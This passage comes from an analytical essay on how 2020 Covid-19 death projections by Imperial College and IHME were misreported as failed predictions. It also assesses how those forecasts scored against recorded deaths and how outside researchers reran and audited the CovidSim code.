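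Birx said the models' predictions did not match what had happened in China, South Korea or Italy, so either a large number of people had caught the virus without symptoms or "we have the transmission completely wrong". She did not mention that all three governments had acted to stop the virus. Since the United States has about five times Italy's population, she reasoned, Italy "should have close to 400,000 deaths", and it was nowhere near that. Her arithmetic was roughly right, as a fifth of the 2.2 million deaths projected for the United States is 440,000. But that projection assumes no controls and a finished epidemic, while Italy had been under a national lockdown for over two weeks and its epidemic was still going on. Leaving out the policies made the difference between two scenarios look like a scientific error, which Birx tried to explain through the biology of the virus.

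A reporter also assumed that the modeling had changed, asking about the Ferguson study and "how the modeling has changed". Birx answered by describing the state of antibody testing.

Birx was about to argue for extending restrictions, so a wish to discredit lockdowns doesn't explain her mistake, though it may explain some of the tweets. She also knew about the condition, since five days later she presented the 2.2 million as the toll without mitigation.

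News outlets then reported her remarks. The Washington Examiner (2020) reported both that the British study "was revised" and that Birx was examining the revision, so a reader could take her involvement as official confirmation that the study had been revised. The newspaper also gave the new toll as "20,000 or less" in one sentence and "about 20,000" in the next, which turned Ferguson's upper limit into a central estimate. Fox News left out the British numbers but kept her conclusion. Casiano (2020), in *Dr. Deborah Birx*, wrote that "extreme predictions" did not match the incoming data.

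| Speaker or outlet | Wording | What had gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ferguson, 25 March | "unlikely to exceed about 20,000 with effectively a lockdown" | Nothing essential |
| The Federalist, 26 March | "now predicts" deaths "will not exceed 20,000" | The policy, the source in Report 9 and the hedge |
| Lifeboat Foundation's copy | "drastically downgraded estimates" | The difference between a new estimate and a different row of the table |
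| Birx, 26 March | "They've adjusted that number in the UK to 20,000" | The policies, the source and the difference between rows |
| Washington Examiner, 26 March | "now expected to be at about 20,000" | The same, and the fact that 20,000 was a ceiling |

### Ferguson's reply and the corrections

Ferguson replied on Twitter the same day. In his first post, which National Review reproduced, he wrote that some people had taken his evidence to mean that his team had "substantially revised" its assessments. Prestigiacomo, who wrote the Daily Wire story, added the thread to it. "Our lethality estimates remain unchanged", Ferguson wrote, and the virus seemed if anything slightly more transmissible than his team had thought. His evidence to MPs had described deaths with the new measures in place, and he still expected up to about 500,000 deaths without them. He repeated this on Friday, according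 to The Washington Times (2020).

The thread was accurate on the main point, but Ferguson's no-action total of 500,000 should have gone up slightly. Report 9 already gave a total of 550,000 for an R0 of 2.6, and he now believed that R0 was about 3. Nobody seems to have questioned him about this, as the argument was about a reduction that hadn't happened.

The Daily Wire's correction to *Epidemiologist Behind Highly-Cited Coronavirus Model Drastically Downgrades Projection* withdrew the suggestion that Ferguson had called his model wrong, but kept the claim that he had "provided a downgraded projection given the new data and current mitigation steps". The new data pointed to higher figures, and the mitigation steps put Britain in a different scenario, so neither had led him to downgrade his projection.

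Other writers were more accurate. National Review pointed out that Ferguson hadn't walked the model back. The Dispatch's *Did a British Scientist Retract His Prediction* cited Report 9's total of 26,000 deaths or fewer over two years under strict measures. That is the highest total with all four measures in place at an R0 of 2.0, the lowest value in the report. At the central value of 2.4, the highest total is 39,000.

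Sullum gave the fullest explanation on 27 March in the libertarian magazine Reason. He set out the highest and lowest British death totals in Report 9, 550,000 and 5,600, with the R0 and the measures assumed for each, and quoted the condition that Report 9 had called "unlikely". His article showed that 20,000 was within the range Report 9 had published for strict measures, and that Ferguson had moved from one scenario to another.

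Sullum made mistakes too, which shows how hard the table was to use. He wrote that the largest totals "were never plausible, as the paper itself said", but the paper said only that the absence of controls and precautions was unlikely. He also contrasted Ferguson's forecast of an intensive care peak by mid-April with the paper's peak in late November or early December. The later peak was almost certainly the rebound the team projected once about five months of measures ended, so these were two different peaks in the same kind of scenario.

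His other argument was that a higher R0 meant more undetected infections, and therefore a fatality rate below 0.9%. That inference is reasonable if one starts from British cases and deaths. But Ferguson's team had based its rate on data from Wuhan and the repatriation flights, which faster spread in Britain did not change. The antibody surveys later supported a rate of 0.9% or more.

Ferguson himself and some conservative and libertarian outlets had given the correct reading within two days. This case and those that follow show how a conditional figure came to be repeated as a prediction. We can't tell from them how often this happened without counting correct and incorrect reports in a representative sample of coverage.

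### The leaked Johns Hopkins projection

An expert publicly stated the condition behind the 20,000 figure, but it was left out when the figure was repeated. The condition behind the Johns Hopkins projection of early May was dropped within the government, when officials put part of Justin Lessler's unfinished work, which he had not offered as a forecast, into the slides that the New York Times published.

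Those slides showed one path without identifying which of the many possibilities in Lessler's model it represented. KFF Health News included part of the condition in its headline, saying that deaths would nearly double "as States Relax Restrictions", but it also called the work a Trump administration model. When the White House disowned the document, it addressed who was responsible for the figure but did not explain the assumptions behind it.

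Daily deaths then fell instead of rising, so the published path failed badly as a forecast. Whether it was also a poor conditional projection depends on how much contact it assumed, which the slides did not show.

### Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, 12 May

A week later, Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky made a broader charge at a Senate health committee hearing. He had been arguing that schools should reopen in the autumn, district by district, because very few children died of the disease. He told Fauci that history would show "wrong prediction after wrong prediction after wrong prediction, starting with Ferguson in England", according to the Senate transcript.

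Paul did not say which of Ferguson's numbers he meant. If he meant the 500,000 or the 2.2 million, the condition for those figures was never met, so the death count could not show that Ferguson was wrong. If he meant the 20,000, Ferguson was wrong because he had put the toll too low, which would not support Paul's complaint about "doom and gloom".

By this point the charge included Ferguson's name but not the condition, the source or even the number, which made it very hard to answer. Fauci asked for the remaining 32 seconds and did not mention Ferguson. He said that he gave advice on public health and not on the economy, that he had never claimed to be the only voice, and that doctors were now seeing a strange inflammatory syndrome in some infected children. He called himself "very reserved in making broad predictions". His reply was sensible about his own role, but it left the charge against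 the modellers unanswered in the record.

Earlier in the hearing, Fauci had warned the committee that if states skipped the checkpoints in the federal guidelines, they might see "little spikes that might turn into outbreaks". He had also said that students could not count on a vaccine or treatment by the start of the autumn term. Paul then objected to a national strategy in which "nobody is going to go to school", and the chairman invited Fauci to clarify whether he had suggested keeping schools shut, which he had not. Paul may have been attacking only a general attitude, but the chairman evidently thought that listeners could mistake a remark about vaccines for a recommendation about schools.

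Paul also said that people who expected a surge after reopening should admit their error if none came, "because I think that is what is going to happen". This prediction can be fairly tested because states were reopening, as it assumed. Senators that day cited an official toll of 80,000 deaths, and by 4 August the CDC had counted about 156,000. The total alone does not prove that reopening caused the increase, but the virus had not taken the benign course that Paul described for most of the country.

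### The Commons debate of January 2022

On 18 January 2022 Bob Seely, a Conservative MP, opened a debate on forecasting and modelling in Westminster Hall, the second debating chamber of the House of Commons. He said the use of modelling was close to "a national scandal" and blamed ministers, health officials and journalists as well as the modellers (House of Commons, *Covid-19*, 2022).

Seely's list mixed conditional scenarios with a plain forecast. He cited Imperial's "500,000 dead prediction", which he said had panicked the government, but left out that the figure assumed no action. He also cited Ferguson's remark in July 2021 that 100,000 daily cases were "almost inevitable", a forecast that failed that summer, as Seely said. Finally, he cited the previous month's Omicron scenarios, in which he said several universities had predicted 5,000 deaths a day, with 3,000 as the best case.

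The Omicron example prompted an exchange between Aaron Bell and Seely. Bell, a Conservative who had once built models for a betting company, said that he used to find out quickly when a model was wrong, because customers won money from it. Nobody could rerun the Covid-19 pandemic, he said, and "there is no counterfactual". Seely interrupted that there was one "called real life", since the government had declined to lock down in December and the projected deaths had not occurred.

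Seely had a point, because a government that declines to act comes much closer to meeting the condition of a no-further-action scenario. The outcome can then be used to test the projection. But Bell answered that the models had assumed people would not change their behaviour, and people had voluntarily stopped going to pubs and shops. Omicron had also turned out milder than Delta, the variant before it. The December test therefore counts against the assumptions about severity and behaviour, and only indirectly against the models' account of how infections spread.

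Maggie Throup, the health minister who replied, said that one December model covered Omicron severities from 10% to 100% of Delta's. If so, its lowest death totals should have been far below its highest. The best case of 3,000 and worst case of 5,000 that Seely quoted are hard to reconcile with that range, unless he was quoting another model or only this one's higher estimates.

Other members objected to how the government had used the numbers. Steve Baker said that the Prime Minister had phoned him before a lockdown in 2020 after seeing projections of 4,500 deaths a day, and that outside scientists had discredited these within days. He wanted an office of research integrity in the Cabinet Office to check models and their assumptions. Bell complained that the inputs were out of date. When MPs voted in June 2021 on delaying the end of restrictions, the model before them assumed that the Pfizer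 vaccine prevented 89% of hospital admissions, while new official data put it at 96%. The share of people still at risk was 11% in the model and 4% in the data, nearly a threefold difference.

Miriam Cates, a former science teacher, compared a projection to a pupil's hypothesis, which the class tests in the laboratory. The comparison works for a forecast, but an unmitigated scenario can't be tested against events if people intervene to prevent the outcome it projects.

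Defenders of the modelling said critics had mistaken scenarios for predictions. Fleur Anderson, for Labour, quoted Graham Medley, the epidemiologist who chaired SPI-M, as saying that its scenarios "are not meant to be predictions of what will actually happen". She conceded that the government had explained them badly, and cited a parliamentary committee's finding that responsibility for communicating data was unclear. Throup agreed that the outputs were not forecasts and asked for like-for-like comparisons.

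Some of the defenders then claimed more for the modelling than their own argument supported. Throup said that past modelling had "proved remarkably accurate in many cases", but gave no example of a scenario whose conditions had been met. Brendan O'Hara, of the Scottish National Party, said that modelling had succeeded in predicting how many people would have died without a lockdown. Because there was a lockdown, no death count can confirm that claim or refute the 500,000 figure.

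The debate ended without a vote. Seely later asked a committee for time on the floor of the House so that people could "come and defend the modelling", according to the UK Parliament transcript of that meeting.

### How far the modellers invited the reading

Critics can answer that the modellers were to blame for this because they led with the largest number and gave no probabilities. Some of the modellers' wording supports this criticism. Report 9 introduced its totals for an unmitigated epidemic with "we would predict", and few newspaper readers would have known that "unmitigated" meant no action of any kind. IHME put "forecasts" and "forecasting" into its titles, so readers can hardly be blamed for treating its figures as predictions.

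The criticism of leading with the largest number applies less to Report 9, whose title mentions no death toll and whose summary omits the figure of 510,000 deaths. Ferguson gave MPs the estimate of 20,000 deaths together with the policy it assumed. It was mostly journalists and politicians who put the largest number first, and Birx did so on her slide of 31 March.

The Daily Wire's story also does not fit this explanation well. Its readers learned that the 500,000 figure applied only if nobody acted and that Britain had locked down, yet they still read of a "massive revision". Besides the condition attached to each number, they needed to know that both numbers had been in the same paper all along. In his thread of 26 March, Ferguson contrasted deaths under the new measures with deaths without them. He might have prevented much of the confusion if he had drawn the same contrast in his answer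 about the 20,000.

The complaint that the figures came without probabilities is stronger. Report 9 gave no estimate of what its authors expected to happen, so many readers took the most striking total as that estimate, and a later, lower number looked like a retreat. Cates said that some of the Omicron figures were "given no likelihood". Bell wanted ministers to plan for a stated percentile, such as the 90th or 95th, and to weigh the cost of precautions like an insurance premium. That would work for uncertainty about the virus but is harder for uncertainty about policy, because a government adviser who published the odds of a lockdown would be forecasting the decisions of the ministers he advises.

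Medley's defence also does not account for the publication of the modelling papers. In the passage that Anderson quoted, Medley said that SPI-M wrote its scenarios for government decisions and "not to inform public understanding directly". But Throup told the same debate that the papers were regularly released online for everyone to challenge. Once they were public, journalists and MPs were going to use them, whoever they were written for.

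Baker attributed the largest numbers to experts' tendency towards pessimism, since they escape blame if events turn out better. That incentive is real, but it can't fully explain Ferguson's figures. His best-known figure for the policy Britain actually followed was too low, and MPs questioned him about it in June 2020.

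## How the IHME forecasts scored against recorded deaths

Nobody can check the Imperial team's projection of 510,000 deaths against events, because it assumed an uncontrolled epidemic and Britain imposed controls. IHME's forecasts for the next few days or weeks are easier to test because they assumed that distancing would stay in place, and it mostly did in late March and April 2020. Even a change of policy would have had little effect on deaths in the fortnight after a forecast. The Imperial team's timings put death roughly three weeks after infection, so nearly everyone who would die in that fortnight already had the virus when IHME published its numbers.

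### Error and coverage

Statisticians usually test forecasts in two ways. To calculate *average error*, they divide the absolute difference between the central forecast and recorded deaths in each place by the recorded deaths, then average the results. *Coverage* is the share of forecast intervals that contain the recorded number, which should be about 95% for 95% intervals.

The states and numbers in this example are invented.

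| State | Forecast deaths | 95% interval | Recorded deaths | Inside? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 14 to 27 | 25 | Yes | 20% |
| B | 50 | 42 to 59 | 40 | No | 25% |
| C | 8 | 4 to 13 | 10 | Yes | 20% |
| D | 100 | 88 to 113 | 125 | No | 20% |
| E | 30 | 22 to 39 | 24 | Yes | 25% |

Three of the five intervals contain the outcome, so coverage is 60%, and the average error is 22%. If the modeller doubles the width of every interval without changing the forecasts, the outcomes for States B and D fall inside their intervals and coverage rises to 100%, but the average error is still 22%. A modeller can raise coverage this way without improving the forecasts, so the two tests should be used together.

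### Next-day forecasts for the states

Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning as We Go*, compared IHME's forecast for each state with the deaths that Johns Hopkins University recorded there the next day. The death count fell inside IHME's 95% interval in only 27% of states on 30 March, 33% on 31 March, 24% on 1 April and 49% on 2 April. So 51% to 76% of the counts fell outside the intervals, when only about 5% should have. Marchant and colleagues calculated that, with this number of states, any coverage below 88% differs significantly from 95%, so the misses were far too many to be due to chance.

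On 30 March, recorded deaths were below the forecast interval in 47% of states and above it in 26%. The next day, they were below it in 16% and above it in 51%. Reporting delays probably explain much of this change, since 30 March was a Monday and health departments often fall behind at weekends and catch up on Tuesday. But an interval for reported deaths should allow for late reports.

Chin, Samia and colleagues, whose team overlapped with Marchant's, ran a similar test on New York State in *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020), using forecasts made one to 14 days ahead. Together the two studies cover three versions of IHME's model.

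| Version of the model | Coverage across the states, next day (Marchant and colleagues) | Coverage in New York, 1 to 14 days ahead (Chin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| First version, to 2 April | 24% to 49% | 54% |
| April versions | 74% to 100% | 74% |
| New method, from early May | 45% (one day only) | 53% |

Coverage improved in April, after IHME changed how it calculated its intervals. Marchant and colleagues found that the intervals had become much wider relative to the predicted peak, but the central forecasts were no more accurate. In New York, the April intervals ran from roughly 300 to 2,000 deaths a day. Intervals that wide were of little use to a hospital, though they represented what IHME knew more accurately than the narrow March intervals did.

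IHME's new method in early May made coverage worse again. IHME now smoothed the recorded deaths so heavily before fitting the model that each day's figure included counts from up to ten days on either side. Its intervals described the underlying trend, but evaluators compared them with raw daily counts. Marchant and colleagues objected that people allocating resources face the local risk, not a smoothed average. IHME's choice is defensible for planning hospital beds, since delays in reporting deaths don't change how many beds are needed, but a reader who used the interval to predict the next day's reported deaths would often have been wrong.

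Marchant and colleagues also concluded that the May version systematically overestimated daily deaths, but their evidence is limited because they tested it on only four days, from Saturday 2 May to Tuesday 5 May. Recorded deaths fell below the forecast's lower limit in 47%, 59% and 71% of states on the first three days, but in 25% on the Tuesday, when they exceeded the upper limit in 20%. Chin and colleagues followed New York until 5 June and still found that the forecast intervals had poor coverage. However, the New York Times death series they used for IHME jumped in early May, when the newspaper began to include probable deaths.

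Other groups' intervals were also too narrow. Chin and colleagues tested three more models, from the University of Texas, Los Alamos National Laboratory and an independent modeller, Youyang Gu. Across these and the IHME model, only 10.2% of forecasts came within 10% of the death counts used to train the models. Recorded deaths fell outside Gu's intervals 31% of the time. Los Alamos came closest to 95% coverage, but it published nothing until 16 April, after the main lockdown decisions.

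### The totals for August

Forecasts running to 4 August depended much more on what governors did next. The table compares IHME's successive forecasts of total US deaths with the CDC's count of 156,311 by that date. Most of the totals come from IHME's own releases, including IHME (2020) for 13 and 17 April. The 1 April total comes from IHME's 2 April update, which Manchester Ink Link reprinted. The University of Washington Department of Global Health posted the 8 April total, and Joe.My.God.'s *New Model Forecasts COVID Deaths At 74K By Mid-July* (2020) reposted a report in The Hill on the 27 April total. A dash marks a total given without an interval.

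| Date in 2020 | Projected US deaths | Interval | Shortfall against 156,311 | Count inside interval? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,000 | 38,000 to 162,000 | 48% | Yes | IHME |
| 1 April | 93,765 | 41,399 to 177,381 | 40% | Yes | Manchester Ink Link |
| 5 April | 81,766 | 49,431 to 136,401 | 48% | No | IHME |
| 8 April | 60,415 | – | 61% | – | University of Washington Department of Global Health |
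| 13 April | 68,841 | – | 56% | – | IHME |
| 17 April | 60,308 | 34,063 to 140,381 | 61% | No | IHME |
| 27 April | 74,073 | 56,563 to 130,666 | 53% | No | Joe.My.God. |
| 28 April | 72,860 | – | 53% | – | GeekWire |
| 4 May | 134,475 | 95,092 to 242,890 | 14% | Yes | IHME |
| 20 May | 143,357 | 115,378 to 207,364 | 8% | Yes | IHME |

Every total IHME forecast was too low, and from 1 April to 17 April the forecasts moved further from the final count even as data accumulated. The intervals from late March and 1 April contained that count, but those from later in April did not. Because all seven intervals concern the same number, they amount to little more than a single test of coverage.

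The change of method in May improved these long-range totals but worsened the daily coverage. Both can happen because a model can follow the overall course of an epidemic well and still predict day-to-day changes in reported deaths poorly. The totals were also easier to forecast in May because the forecast period was shorter and more of the deaths had already happened.

Gregory Roth, a senior faculty member at IHME, told CNN (2020) that the early April revisions resulted from new data and better methods for estimating uncertainty. Murray defended the revisions on 17 April, when critics were calling the forecasts both too optimistic and too pessimistic. He said that any forecast, whether of health, the economy or the weather, was only as accurate and reliable as its data. He is right that forecasters should revise when new data arrive, but poor data can't excuse a narrow uncertainty interval,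 because modellers are supposed to widen the interval when the data are poor.

### Too high in one week, too low by the summer

Within about a week, IHME's forecast of UK deaths had been both too high and too low. On 6 April, IHME projected 66,314 deaths by 4 August, with an interval of 55,022 to 79,995. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation*, Sylvia Richardson, president-elect of the Royal Statistical Society, called the projections "both extreme and too precise". David Spiegelhalter, a Cambridge statistician, expected them to change a lot as new data arrived.

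On 7 April, IHME announced in *Correction in Uncertainty Intervals for Cumulative COVID-19 Death Forecasts in Europe* (2020) that it had uploaded the wrong ranges, and it corrected the interval to 14,573 to 219,211 deaths. This answered the complaint that the forecast was too precise, but the upper limit was now 15 times the lower one, which made the interval of very little use to a government for planning.

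Ferguson objected to the hospital figures in particular. He told the Guardian that IHME's figures for current deaths and NHS bed use were at least twice as high as they should have been, Channel 4 reported. IHME expected peak demand for 102,794 hospital beds when 17,765 were available, according to CNN (2020). IHME replied that it had designed the forecasts to be updated daily and that Britain was still at an early stage.

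By 12 April the projected death total had fallen to about 37,000. In the Science Media Centre's *expert comments on the updated IHME model*, Spiegelhalter still found the projections "unduly pessimistic". He pointed out that the model had Britain needing 62,000 hospital beds that day with only 18,000 available, which did not fit reality. Babak Javid, an infectious disease consultant at Cambridge, noticed that IHME had raised its figure for British intensive care beds from about 800 to 6,800, and suspected that the model was extremely sensitive to such inputs. That change can explain a smaller projected shortage of beds, but probably not the fall in projected deaths, because IHME calculated the need for beds from deaths.

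The Independent reported that a further revision took the total to 23,791. James Naismith, director of the Rosalind Franklin Institute, defended IHME in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the second update of the IHME models*, saying that its graphs had always shown the full range of outcomes and that its British forecasts improved with more data. The first point is fair for the corrected graphs, but the August total did not support the second. The UK had recorded 46,706 deaths by 11 August, by the counting method then in use, so the first forecast was 42% too high and the third 49% too low. Even the 37,000 that Spiegelhalter thought pessimistic was about a fifth too low, though he was right about the beds. On 4 May IHME raised the total again, from 27,100 to 40,555.

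IHME's 5 April forecast for the United States was too high for April and too low for August. It projected that daily deaths would peak at 3,130 on 16 April and total 81,766 in all. On 17 April, IHME put the actual peak at 2,481 deaths on 15 April, one day earlier and about a fifth lower than forecast. But 156,311 deaths had been recorded by August. That total was equivalent to 63 days at the actual peak rate, compared with 26 days at the peak rate in the forecast, so the epidemic had a lower peak and lasted much longer than IHME had projected.

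IHME's forecasts of the intensive care beds needed in New York were also too high at first and then too low. Chin and colleagues found that the actual number of patients on 1 April was below the interval of every forecast IHME made from 25 to 31 March. From the third week of April the forecasts were too low, and late that month IHME projected that New York would need no intensive care beds for Covid-19 by mid-May. The early overestimates were partly due to IHME's assumptions about treatment, which it revised on 5 April using data from several states.

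Chin and colleagues suggest that such overestimates had serious consequences. They cite a New York directive of 25 March, issued because officials expected hospitals to run out of beds. Under it, hospitals discharged more than 4,500 Covid-19 patients to nursing homes. IHME released its first forecasts the day after the directive, so those forecasts can't have prompted it, though other projections may have contributed.

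### What made the April totals too low

Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) identified the IHME model's main weaknesses in *Caution Warranted*, published in the Annals of Internal Medicine on 14 April. They accepted that hospitals might run short of beds and that stay-at-home orders should continue, but objected to a statistical model "with no epidemiologic basis". The model fitted early deaths to a bell-shaped curve, although several curves can fit the same early data and lead to very different totals. It assumed that distancing would work equally well everywhere and would last. Its intervals, though already broad, left out errors in the data and in the model itself.

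They also warned against reading the upper limit as a worst case, because the model implied that the virus would infect fewer than 5% of people, and a wider epidemic would kill more than the upper limit. In New York, for example, IHME projected 10,243 deaths on 27 March, with an upper limit of 26,444, and 15,546 on 30 March, with an upper limit of 22,255. On 4 May it projected 32,132, with a lower limit of 29,248, which was higher than both earlier upper limits.

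The April totals were too low because the shape of the curve forced deaths to fall about as fast as they had risen, and because the model assumed that distancing would last. The intervals were also too narrow, which understated how far off the totals might be but did not lower the totals themselves.

The timing of the deaths helps to separate these two causes. Johns Hopkins had counted 83,249 American deaths by 13 May, according to Patient Care Online's *COVID-19 Update* (2020). Most of those people must have caught the virus by about 22 April, when most distancing orders were still in force. Yet the count was already 23,000 above the 60,308 deaths that IHME had projected on 17 April for the whole period to August. The gap eventually reached 96,000, so about a quarter of it opened before lifting restrictions could have had much effect. Most of that quarter was due to the curve, though people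 had begun to move about more in April and New York City had added presumed deaths to its count.

The 27 April forecast failed even faster. It projected 74,073 deaths by August, but the count had already reached 73,573 on 7 May, according to Patient Care Online. IHME had by then recognised part of the problem, attributing the increase in its 27 April forecast to "flatter and thus longer epidemic peaks" in many states. Relaxed distancing very likely accounts for a large part of the other 73,000 deaths, recorded between 13 May and 4 August. Some would have occurred even under strict distancing, because the decline would have been slow, and death counts alone can't show how many.

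*How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (2021), an article in a philosophy of medicine journal, argues that critics misunderstood the model and that these totals were conditional projections, not forecasts. On this view, the misunderstanding kept the public from seeing how dire the projections were. If 60,000 people would die even with strict distancing, anyone who expected states to relax it should have expected more deaths. This is a good defence of the totals against deaths in June and July. It doesn't explain the next-day misses of late March or why deaths had passed the August total by 13 May, and IHME itself had called the numbers forecasts.

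### Later models and ensembles

IHME's later models did better. Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, screened 386 models and compared the seven that covered many countries and had dated records of their forecasts. For forecasts released in October 2020, the median error in total deaths rose from 1.0% one week ahead to 26.9% twelve weeks ahead. IHME's error was 9.4% at six weeks and 24.6% at twelve, second lowest after a model from the University of Southern California. The evaluators belonged to IHME's own forecasting team, but they published their data and code so that others could check the result. By October IHME was using a transmission model, so these scores don't show that the curve it used in the spring was accurate.

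Percentage errors also look smaller for total deaths than for new deaths, because the total includes people who had already died when the modeller made the forecast. Suppose a state has 1,000 deaths and a modeller expects 1,200 a week later, but the count reaches 1,300. The forecast of total deaths is 8% too low, while the forecast of new deaths, 200 instead of 300, is 33% too low. This helps explain why IHME's spring model could score respectably on one test and terribly on another. *Effect of mitigation measures on the spreading of COVID-19 in hard-hit states* reports that IHME's 21 April projection of total deaths by 27 April had an average error of only 10.7% across the states.

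Friedman and colleagues also tested forecasts of when daily deaths would peak. Forecasts made eight weeks ahead had a median error of 29 days, and the models tended to predict first peaks about a week too early.

An *ensemble* combines the forecasts of several models into one, so that some of their errors cancel out. In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub to collect forecasts and publish an ensemble every week. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 of the hub's models on short-term forecasts of weekly deaths in 55 locations, from late April 2020 to October 2021. Accuracy varied widely between models and within each model over time. The ensemble was more consistent and, overall, more accurate than any contributing model. *A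 retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) noted that little evidence had been published on the models' uncertainty estimates, and tested 22 models and three ensembles on forecasts from 2021.

Combining models doesn't correct an assumption they all share. The Hub asked teams for unconditional forecasts, which allow for every way policy and behaviour might change. Cramer and colleagues report that most models instead depended on assumptions about policy and behaviour, and that only seven of the 28 explicitly assumed distancing or other behaviour would change over the forecast period. In one of its early summaries of four-week forecasts, the CDC noted that all but one group's models assumed existing distancing would continue. An average of those models would have evened out their differences over how fast deaths were falling, but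 it would still have assumed that states kept their restrictions.

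## Reruns and audits of the Imperial model

Outside researchers had to rerun the Imperial model to test it, whereas anyone could check IHME's early forecasts against the next day's death count. Some researchers used the same inputs to see whether they got the same results, and others varied the inputs to see how much the results changed.

### The dispute over the code

Ferguson's team published Report 9 without the computer program behind it. *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020) quoted Ferguson as saying that the code was "all in my head, completely undocumented" and that nobody else would be able to use it. The paper argued that the more a decision depends on a program, the more rigorously the program should be specified and tested. It also called for a reasoned case that the structure and parameter values of the old influenza model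 suited the new disease. It cited the Boeing 737 Max crashes as an example of what careless reuse can lead to.

The team released the program, CovidSim, in April 2020. Ferguson (2023), in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, attributed the month's delay to 18-hour working days, constant changes to the code, and an offer of help from Microsoft. Before the release, engineers from GitHub, which Microsoft owns, rewrote the program with the team so that outsiders could follow it. John Carmack, a games programmer who had helped a little, said it had been a single 15,000-line file, according to posts quoted in the forum thread *COVID-19 CovidSim Model*.

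The released code that critics read in spring 2020 was a tidied version of the program behind Report 9. Software engineers still called it "horrible" and "a buggy mess", according to Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (Chawla, 2020). The article also cited a blog post from May that agreed the code was "horrible" but said one should expect this of scientists who aren't software specialists.

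Whether the program's faults changed the death totals matters more than how ugly its code was. One fault was that the results depended on the computer. Imperial released the original code in July 2020 after a freedom of information request, with a note that it would reproduce Report 9 exactly only on a Windows machine with 32 processor cores. A reader pointed this out in the online letters about *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020). The results probably varied because the program divided its work among the processors, so another machine would use the random numbers in a different order.

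This made the work hard to check, but it affects the results only if random variation between runs does. *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020), the paper those letters were about, found that total deaths varied by around 5% from run to run, and the date of the peak by around five days. A 5% variation can't explain the gap between Report 9's projections of 510,000 deaths with no action and 258,000 with the best mitigation package, but it could explain why closing schools and universities alone gave 501,000, which is less than 2% below the total for no action.

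Rice and colleagues also found a mismatch between Report 9 and the published input files. The report describes a package that closes schools and universities, isolates cases, quarantines households and keeps over-70s apart, but the input file for that package leaves universities open. If the team used the same settings in March, the 363,000 deaths listed for the package are for a slightly different policy from the one described.

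### What the reproduction established

Stephen Eglen of the University of Cambridge tested CovidSim in May 2020. He co-founded Codecheck, which reruns the programs behind scientific papers. According to the university, his summary files were identical to Ferguson's, and most of his totals differed from those printed in Report 9 by less than 5%. He did not review the epidemiology.

A reader's letter correctly objected that Eglen had tested the rewritten program, not the original. Rice and his coauthors replied that they could have obtained the original through a freedom of information request, but that their conclusions would have been the same. A group of computational scientists from Amsterdam, London and Poznań later ran the original code on Microsoft's cloud service and reproduced Report 9's numbers exactly, though they failed to do so on a Linux machine.

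By early 2021, outsiders had confirmed that Imperial's program produced the published numbers from Imperial's inputs, which rules out a copying error or an invented figure. The reruns did not test whether the inputs were right. If the team had mistakenly entered a fatality ratio of 0.09% instead of 0.9%, Eglen would still have reproduced the resulting total of about 51,000 deaths.

In his first statement to the Inquiry, Ferguson distinguished *verification*, which tests whether the code solves the model's equations correctly, from *validation*, which tests whether the model describes the real epidemic well enough. He said formal verification is rarely feasible for epidemic models, and that even journals seldom ask anyone to review the code. The government's modelling groups relied mainly on comparing models that different teams had built independently.

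Report 12, a later Imperial paper covering every country, used a much simpler model and gave almost the same main totals for the UK as the original Imperial model. The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine's separate model gave very similar ones. A serious bug is therefore very unlikely to have distorted the 510,000 figure, and a hand calculation also comes close to it. The agreement is weaker evidence that the inputs were right, because the teams used much the same early data and could have shared a mistake.

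### Fitting the model to the first wave

Rice and colleagues, four physicists at the University of Edinburgh, compared the model with what had happened since March. In their simulations, all four of Report 9's suppression measures began on 23 March and lasted 91 days. They calibrated the early epidemic to produce about 15,600 deaths by 9 April, then tried different values of R0. Values between 3.0 and 3.5 best matched the recorded deaths in England, Wales and Scotland, and the abstract gives "about 3.5". The highest value in Report 9 was 2.6.

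The abstract says that the model "would have produced a good forecast" with the higher R0. But nobody had settled on that value by mid-March, and the death count for 9 April came more than three weeks after Report 9. Once a modeller has matched the model to the deaths on that date and chosen the R0 that fits best, the main remaining test is whether the model reproduces how deaths levelled off under lockdown. It passed that test, but this is much easier than forecasting the wave in advance. Rice and colleagues also acknowledged that changes to other inputs could have produced the same fit.

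The rerun needed an R0 outside Report 9's range and an earlier start to the epidemic, so its results don't show that the original predictions were accurate. The University of Edinburgh nevertheless announced that the results "verify that the predictions made from the original model were accurate".

The share of people infected provides a separate check, because Rice and colleagues did not fit the model to it. In the best fit, about 10% of the population caught the virus in the first wave, while antibody surveys in June found about 5%. The team suggested that infections had been concentrated among the over-70s, given the many deaths in care homes, and noted an argument that the surveys missed some immune people. If the surveys were right, the model reached the correct number of deaths by combining twice the actual number of infections with half the actual fatality ratio. Using an estimated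 fatality ratio for England that includes care homes, 1.43% instead of 0.9%, would account for much of that difference.

Ferguson put R0 at 2.8 to 3, somewhat below the Edinburgh estimate. He said one reason for the faster spread was a mutation in the European virus that the Wuhan virus didn't have, which his team could hardly have allowed for. He concluded from the higher R0 that only the strictest package in Report 9 could have been expected to make the epidemic shrink. The milder three-measure packages in the table presented to ministers would therefore probably have failed to suppress the epidemic in Britain.

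### How extra measures could mean more deaths

Report 9 had projected that some stricter packages of measures would lead to more deaths than looser ones if all measures ended after a few months. Rice and colleagues showed how this happened by separating the simulated infections by age.

In the model, isolating cases, quarantining households and distancing the over-70s produces an epidemic with a single peak. Most of those infected are younger people, few of whom die, and much less virus is circulating by the time the over-70s resume normal contact. Adding school closures flattens this peak, but infections surge among the young when schools reopen. The over-70s then stop distancing while many younger people are still infectious, and a third, deadlier peak follows among the old.

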